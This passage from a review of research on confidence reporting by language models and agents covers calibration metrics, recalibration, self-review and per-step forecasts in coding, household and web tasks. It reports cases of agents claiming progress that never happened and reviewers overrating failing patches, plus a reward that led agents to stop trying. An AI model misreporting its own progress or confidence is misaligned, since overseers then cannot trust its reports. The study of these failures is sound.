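where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A distribution that didn't add up to 100% got a reward of −1. After training, Qwen3-4B's AUROC on open-ended questions was between 0.742 and 0.752 with all three prompts. The distribution still had the lowest ECE, at 0.093, compared with 0.254 for a single confidence. So an untrained model seems to need the list to rank its answers well, while a trained one can manage without it.

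### Recalibrating a whole list

An engineer with records of past answers can also correct a list after the model has written it. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability, divide by a constant τ (called the temperature) and turn the results back into probabilities. This is the same as

new probability = p^(1/τ) ÷ sum of p^(1/τ) over the list

τ is set to the value that works best on a separate set of examples. With τ = 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before normalising, so 50% for the Coke, 45% for the Sprite and 5% for the apple become 44%, 42% and 14%. A τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence in its top option, and a τ below 1 raises it.

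On a task with six emotion labels, the correction lowered the open model Mixtral's ECE from 16.9% to 4.9% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 7.8% to 3.9%. It helped less with 60 possible labels, lowering Mixtral's ECE from 15.3% to 10.0%. On film reviews, the best τ for Claude 3 was 0.64, so the model had been underconfident there.

The correction doesn't change which answer is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Like normalising, it can change how plans rank, and it can do so even when every list already adds up to 100%. It is unclear whether this improves the ranking, because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration but not AUROC.

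### Reviewing finished work

Self-probing relies on the idea that errors are easier to see in a finished answer, especially someone else's. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with coding agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent wrote a patch, and other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One made its estimate before the work began and saw only the task and the existing code. A second also saw the finished patch. A third saw the patch too, but was told to look for bugs before estimating. None of the estimating agents could run the code.

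The last three columns give AUROC, then ECE.

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | Standard review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.37 | 0.64, 0.24 |

All the estimates were far too high. Gemini's standard reviewer predicted a 77% success rate on average, but the actual rate was 22%. Seeing the patch didn't help with ranking either. For all three models, AUROC was higher before the work than after a standard review, though none of the differences is significant on its own. For GPT, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.50–0.75 before the work and 0.46–0.70 after the review.

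Kaddour and colleagues suspect that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. On one task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it was unsure of the exact name of an internal option. The reviewer saw tidy code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. If so, showing a model its finished plan can hide a difficulty that should have lowered its confidence.

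Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave better calibration than a standard review or an estimate made beforehand, although estimates made partway through the work had an even lower ECE for GPT and Claude, 0.19 at best. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the new field out and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Looking for bugs cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

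But a reviewer can improve ECE on hard tasks just by being more pessimistic. For GPT, the bug-finding instruction lowered confidence by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on those that didn't, so it didn't help rank working patches above failing ones. Confidence fell more on the failures for Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), as it should in a useful review, but neither difference is statistically significant. Even the bug-finding reviewers had worse Brier scores than if they had always stated the average success rate (0.26 against 0.20 for Claude).

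The experiment also gives little support to the idea that models judge other models' work better than their own. On 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's. Some of that gap may be justified, since GPT's patches succeed more often. But GPT was no better at telling which of Gemini's patches would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.39 on those and 0.55 on its own. Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own.

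Mei and colleagues found that instructions had a similar effect in question answering. They gave a model's reasoning and answer to a new session of the same model. Asking it neutrally to reconsider the confidence slightly worsened average ECE, while asking it to find flaws improved average ECE, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini benefited, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. The original self-probing prompt asks how likely an answer is to be correct, which is closer to the neutral request. The rationale for self-probing may hold only when the reviewer is told to look for errors, and even then not for every model.

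A separate confidence question may not even measure the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence in a separate step and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Across four ordinary models and two question sets, the confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numbers from 0 to 100 and about 0.02 for token probabilities.

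If a model withholds every answer below some confidence, its confidence will predict almost perfectly whether it answers, even if that confidence is an honest but poor estimate of correctness. To test whether this explains the gap between predicting decisions and predicting correctness, Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Four reasoning models also showed the gap. A planner's stated 90% may therefore be better evidence of whether the model would stand by the plan than of whether the plan will work.

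A 2024 study by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, cited by Kaddour and colleagues, also casts doubt on self-review. It found that performance on planning tasks collapsed when language models critiqued their own solutions. The study measured the quality of the solutions, not stated probabilities, and it predates current reasoning models. But it suggests that a planner's objections to its own plan can be wrong, in which case lower confidence after a review would be no improvement.

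### Confidence by step or in the whole

Multi-step prompting is supposed to help the model find the weak point in its reasoning. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared confidence scores for each step with a single score for the whole response. Their agent, a fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters, used a calculator to solve school arithmetic problems in about five steps each. It also answered series of about 13 related questions about a text, and a series counted as correct only if every answer was right.

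To combine the steps, they flag a response if any single step looks wrong, which amounts to using the lowest confidence. (The formula they print takes the minimum of the error probabilities instead, which would flag a response only if every step looked wrong. This is presumably a slip.) These are the AUROCs:

| Source of the confidence | Arithmetic, whole | Arithmetic, by step | Text questions, whole | Text questions, by step |
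|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| A model trained on labelled answers | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Stating confidence for each step helped on the text questions but not on arithmetic, where finding the weak step should have been most useful. GPT-4.1-mini did much better on arithmetic when it judged the whole solution, perhaps because it could work out the answer and compare. On the text questions, every method did better when applied to each step. A single rating there covers 13 separate answers, and the agent's overall rating was no better than chance.

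Some of the gain on the text questions could come from the length of the series. A longer series has more chances to contain an error, and with more confidences, the lowest one also tends to be lower.

The accuracy figures also show correlated errors, which make a product of step confidences too low. The agent got 81.2% of individual answers right. If errors were independent, it would get every answer right in about 6% of series with 13 or 14 questions, but it did so in 16.1% of series. Differences in series length explain some of the gap, and the rest suggests that errors cluster in the harder texts.

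The most direct test of the original rationale used 60 arithmetic problems where the agent reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The agent flagged 5% of these cases when it gave one confidence for the whole solution, and none when it gave a confidence for each step. The trained model flagged 37% when it judged the whole solution and 60% when it judged each step. Judging steps individually can therefore expose a weak one, but asking this agent to state its confidence in each step did not.

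## Confidence reports from agents that act over many steps

Unlike a robot that follows a single plan to bring a Coke, an agent that searches the web for an obscure fact or repairs a large program revises its plan, sometimes dozens of times. An engineer can ask the agent how confident it is before it starts, after any step or once it has finished. Its answers may differ because it has learned something in between, or because they refer to different events. For example, an agent might reasonably give a 40% chance that its next search will turn up something useful, a 20% chance that its current approach will lead to the answer, and an 80% chance that it will eventually find the answer, if it expects to switch to a better approach.

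### Forecasts for household tasks

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, asked for numbers at all three points. They ran eight recent models on 100 tasks in simulated homes. The agent could make two or three decisions in the simplest tasks, such as waving, and 15 in the hardest, which combined several goals, such as washing one's face and then eating bread. At each decision, the agent received a picture from its own viewpoint, a list of the visible objects and a record of its earlier actions.

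The researchers also injected faults, such as a door not responding or the agent dropping what it was holding. The agent got no error message and had to notice each fault from the next picture or the object list. Runs had an average of 0.92 faults, and 49% had none.

Before acting, each agent listed the task requirements it expected to meet and gave the probability that this list would prove exactly right. This probability differs from the chance of success, because an agent that correctly predicts a partial failure is also right. But the agents generally expected to meet nearly every requirement, so a correct prediction and a successful run usually coincide. After the run, each agent listed the requirements it believed it had met and again gave its confidence.

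| Model | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, before, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
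| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The forecasts had AUROCs of 0.715 to 0.872, well above the 0.56 to 0.66 of the five prompts in Yin and colleagues' robot tasks. With one forecast per task, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Asking after the run instead of before it raised the average AUROC only from 0.78 to 0.80, although by then the agent had seen everything that happened.

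The agents were overconfident throughout. Their forecasts fell towards the real outcome as they worked, but even at the end they generally overestimated how much of the task they had completed. All eight judged the outcome more accurately afterwards than beforehand, but they also became more confident, which left the ECE of the final judgements between 0.09 and 0.35. Gemini's average confidence in its reports of its current progress stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% from early to late steps.

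A simple correction removed most of this error. Yang and colleagues replaced each confidence q with

corrected confidence = σ(a × ln[q ÷ (1 − q)] + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). They fitted a and b separately for each model and type of report, always on other tasks than the ones they scored. With a = 1 and b = −2, for example, 95% becomes 72% and 90% becomes 55%. Average ECE before the run fell from 0.36 to 0.10. Like any strictly increasing rescaling, the correction (with a above zero) leaves the ranking unchanged.

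Confidence ratings can have a low ECE even when they do little to separate correct judgements from incorrect ones. Gemini also rated its confidence in its judgements of what each action had changed, and these ratings had an AUROC of 0.53, barely above chance. After correction, they all fell into a narrow band around its average accuracy, so their ECE was 0.0003, the lowest in the experiment.

### Progress that never happened

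After every action, the agents reported whether they had made progress, changed nothing or suffered a setback. Common mistakes were reporting progress when nothing relevant had changed and missing a setback. One agent, asked to wash its face and then eat bread, picked up an eggplant and ate it, reporting progress with 99% and then 96% confidence. Another dropped its bread because of an injected fault, saw its empty hand and concluded with 88% confidence that it had made progress on eating, although the bread was visible on the floor. DeepSeek correctly reported with 99% confidence that it had picked up a mop. The mop fell one step later, and DeepSeek reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed.

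These mistakes carried over into the forecasts. When an agent kept its forecast the same, its confidence in that forecast rose on average after real progress and rose by less after imagined progress. When an agent imagined progress and also changed its forecast, the completion it expected rose by 31 percentage points, while the accuracy of the forecasts fell by 27.

The agents changed their forecasts in only 12.5% of consecutive reports, but when they did, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points, depending on the model. So current models can use what they see to correct a forecast, but an agent asked for one after every step bases it on its own account of the run, which may already be wrong.

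### Web research: a good number, but only at the end

*Last Step Matters* studies longer runs. It tests five open-weight models, from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, that could search the web and read pages. They were given 200 English and 289 Chinese questions about hard-to-find facts, and 157 expert questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The English web questions took 32 steps on average, with a limit of 80 tool calls. Each model attempted each question eight times and reported its confidence at every step.

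Confidence at the final step had a mean AUROC of 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set, compared with about 0.70 for the best of four measures based on token probabilities. For two of the models, the researchers also measured how much the eight attempts agreed. Final confidence ranked answers better than all ten consistency measures on both sets of web questions. On the expert questions, the best consistency measure did better, with 0.78 against 0.76 for one model and 0.82 against 0.74 for the other, but it needs eight complete runs instead of one. In 2023, consistency had done far better than stated confidence on arithmetic.

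The study also bears on an issue in multi-step prompting, which is how to turn a series of numbers into one. Averaged over the 15 combinations, the AUROCs for different rules were:

| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last value | 0.84 |
| Maximum | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.71 |
| Minimum | 0.69 |

A web agent can usually discard a bad search, so the step it is least confident about matters much less than it would in a proof or a recipe.

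Confidence was of little use before the end of a run. In runs of at least 11 steps, stated confidence and every token-probability measure had a mean AUROC of at most 0.60 at the halfway point and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. The best model at the halfway point, Kimi K2.6, reached 0.67. Classifiers that combined all five measures did no better than stated confidence alone.

Confidence reported at the halfway point is close to useless for an operator who wants to stop bad runs early. Flagging every run with a confidence below 90% at that point would catch 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs would fail, compared with 62% of all runs. Using the same threshold at the end would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs would be failures.

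### Paths the agent abandons

The researchers attribute this to path switching, in which an agent gives up its current line of search and starts another. In one run, the question was about a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, reporting 70% and then 65% confidence. It switched to headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize (60%), and then combined the two clues (55%). The combined search led to Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95%. The early scores were for searches that contributed nothing to the answer.

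A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of runs on the English web questions, 70% on the Chinese questions and 37% on the expert questions. Runs on the English web questions averaged 8.5 switches. The true figures are probably higher, since the program missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers marked in a sample.

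Confidence had almost no relation to the outcome just before the last switch, but a clear relation five steps after it. To check whether question difficulty alone could explain this, the researchers sorted the English questions by how often one model, GLM-4.7, had solved them. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

This fits the explanation, but the cause could be getting near the end rather than settling on a path. Five steps after the last switch, a run is closer to its answer than it was before, and confidence becomes more informative near the end anyway. The expert questions also fit the explanation poorly, because early confidence was weakly informative there too, even though most of those runs contained no detected switch.

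### What the agents were asked

The main prompt asked only whether the next action would turn up relevant information, and confidence in one search is unlikely to predict whether the final answer, 15 searches later, will be correct. The wording also makes the calibration figures hard to interpret. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and only 31% of runs succeeded, but it is quite possible that 77% of the searches were useful.

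*Last Step Matters* therefore tests two other ways of asking, using Qwen3.5-122B on the web questions. In one, the model gave its confidence after its reasoning and before the tool call. In the other, a separate call showed the run so far and asked only for a probability, much like self-probing without the reasoning. Both asked for the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. The pattern was the same each time, weak for most of the run and then rising sharply at the end.

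So the odd wording of the main prompt is not the whole explanation. But the two alternative prompts asked how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued along its current path. An agent at a dead end should give a low number even if it fully expects to find another path, and it may then go on to succeed. Switching paths therefore makes these answers worse predictors of final success, almost by definition. None of the three prompts simply asked whether the agent would end up with the right answer.

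### Interrupting a run or starting again

If confidence is informative only at the end of a run, an engineer might do better to act on it then. The researchers used two models to compare two existing methods on all three question sets. The first method monitors confidence during the run and makes the agent stop, reflect and plan again when confidence drops below 80%. The second lets the agent finish. If the final confidence is below 90%, the agent starts over with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, up to ten runs in total.

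Starting over gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps in all six comparisons, and accuracy rose with each additional attempt. This is good evidence against interrupting a web search because of low reported confidence. It is weaker evidence that the final confidence report is useful, because a second attempt can help regardless of why it was made. Restarting the same share of runs at random, as a control, would have shown how much the confidence reports contributed.

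Another model's assessment of a run may be a better early warning than the agent's own confidence. GLM-5.1, a newer model, was used to check GLM-4.7's runs on the English web questions for problems such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81.

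### When actions leave traces

An agent that abandons a search loses only time, but commands on a computer create and alter files, so an early mistake may hinder later steps. The same researchers tested three of the models on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found early confidence more informative than in the searches. AUROCs were between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Detected path switches were also less common, at about two per run.

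The results for software repair are less clear-cut. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source programs. After every tool call, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed within its limit of 70 calls. Models were not asked this in the web experiments. They asked again after the model submitted its repair.

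The researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task, but mostly they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and their AUROC rose over the first steps and then fell below where it had started. This happened because confidence rose quickly on tasks the models went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so confidence on the failed tasks gradually caught up. Several Sonnet models recovered when they reviewed the submitted repair. AUROC rose during the work for most of the OpenAI models, but only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident.

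Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting than after the first step. Models trained to reason did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues likewise found that coding agents that saw a finished patch were no better at judging success than agents that saw only the task. Final confidence reports seem to be reliable specifically in lookup tasks, where the agent either finds a page that fits all the clues or doesn't, whereas a software repair can look finished and still fail a hidden test.

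The customer-service agents that Oh and colleagues tested can also take actions with lasting effects, such as cancelling an order. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 once on each of 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, with another model playing the customer. On every turn, the agent estimated the probability that its current response or action was correct, and the researchers averaged these estimates over the conversation.

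| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.575 | 0.597 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.685 | 0.624 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.523 | 0.469 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.580 | 0.645 |

These are poor results, and the last row means very little, because a 96.5% success rate on 114 tasks leaves only four failures to detect. But the method may understate how well the agents' confidence predicts success, because the average gives "May I have your order number?" as much weight as the decision that settles the case. In the web experiments, averaging over all steps instead of taking the last one lowered AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.71.

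### Search results and error messages

The tools an agent uses can also affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one that had learned to use it through reinforcement learning. They looked only at questions that all three versions answered wrongly, so each version's average confidence measures how sure it was of wrong answers.

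| Questions | Tool | Without it | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and running code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because a search nearly always returns something, often text that shares words with the question, and rarely shows that an answer is wrong. Code can crash, and an error message is hard to mistake for evidence that the answer is right.

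The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were about facts and the code questions were competition mathematics. Even with code, the model was overconfident, giving its wrong answers a confidence of nearly 90%.

### Training confidence on outcomes

All the agents so far, apart from the tool-trained ones, gave whatever number came naturally to them. Hathidara tried to teach an agent better ones. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters attempted household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, six times each, and had to state at every step the chance that the attempt would succeed. Every step then received a reward of

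1 − (c − y)²

where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the whole attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This is 1 minus the Brier score, so honest numbers earn the most on average. Four variants added small bonuses or different weights, and the agent was also rewarded for succeeding.

ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that drop came from learning that failure was common. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts (failed attempts run longer). Average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

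Training also improved the ranking, raising pooled AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara split this gain into its parts. The agent had learned to recognise sooner which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. AUROC based on each task's average confidence, which can only tell tasks apart, rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of the four increases was statistically significant. AUROC between successful and failed attempts at the same task was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, with no significant improvement.

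That second finding rests on only 15 to 20 of the 128 test tasks, the ones with both a success and a failure among their attempts, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed. In a second game, TextWorld, training improved the comparison of attempts over the first three steps, but only to about 0.51, which is still chance. Hathidara also couldn't rule out that the improvement came from the agent learning to write its confidence in the required format.

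A reward for good confidence can also spoil the agent. Xuan and colleagues trained search agents with the reward y − (c − y)². If an agent has a chance p of answering correctly and honestly states p, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

A hopeless answer given with 0% confidence gets a reward of 0, so a serious attempt with a 0.2 chance of being right gains only 0.04 on average over giving up, compared with 0.2 under a plain reward for right answers. On Natural Questions, an agent trained with the confidence-based reward reached an AUROC of 0.94 but got only 22% of the answers right, compared with 43% for an agent rewarded only for right answers. A reward that is always higher for a right answer than for a wrong one kept accuracy at 46% and raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70.

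### Why do early forecasts work in the household and not on the web?

Forecasts made before the first action had an average AUROC of 0.78 in Yang and colleagues' simulated homes, while web agents scored 0.60 or below halfway through their runs. This may be because agents are better at recognising hard tasks than bad attempts. That explanation is an inference from separate results, and no experiment has tested it directly.

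The household tasks ranged from a wave of the hand to a chain of errands, and the instructions make it clear which are harder. Of the 100 tasks, 40 belonged to the two simpler levels and 60 to the two harder ones. If agents succeeded on 80% of the simpler tasks and 25% of the harder ones (made-up figures), a forecaster using only a task's group would have an AUROC of 0.76, close to the observed 0.78, without any information about how a particular run will go. Hathidara's agent showed a similar pattern even before training, with an AUROC of 0.83 between household tasks and 0.61 within them.

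The web questions also varied widely in difficulty. GLM-4.7 got 5% of attempts right in the hardest group of English questions and 91% in the easiest. An agent that knew the difficulty in advance would have made excellent forecasts. But until it searches, an agent can't tell whether the right page for a question about a forgotten headmaster is one search away or hard to find. The halfway figures also leave out runs of fewer than 11 steps, which probably removes many of the easiest questions and makes the rest harder to tell apart.

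Other possible explanations are that the household models were newer and that they forecast the outcome of the whole task, whereas the web agents rated a search or a path. An AUROC for the household forecasts within each level of difficulty would help to decide between these explanations. If it fell towards 0.5, the models would mostly have been recognising hard tasks when they made their early forecasts. Yang and colleagues calculated AUROCs within single runs, but these can't settle the question because they compare an agent's right and wrong reports during one attempt, not a successful attempt with a failed one.

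### One request for one number

Most of these experiments used a single direct request for a confidence, so they test stated confidence in general and don't compare the five prompting methods. The requests also don't all fit neatly into one of those methods. Hathidara asked for an action followed by a number, with no explanation, which is vanilla prompting. Yang and colleagues set their models to a high reasoning effort, so even a "vanilla" number from one of these models comes after a long chain of thought. Barkan and colleagues asked a separate question after each tool call, which resembles self-probing, but the question was about the future of the run rather than a finished answer.

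The three-way test on web questions is the closest to a comparison of methods, but it used only one model and no top-k prompt. Top-k might be worth trying there. An agent halfway through a search could list its remaining approaches with a probability for each, and so assign some probability to the one it will switch to next.
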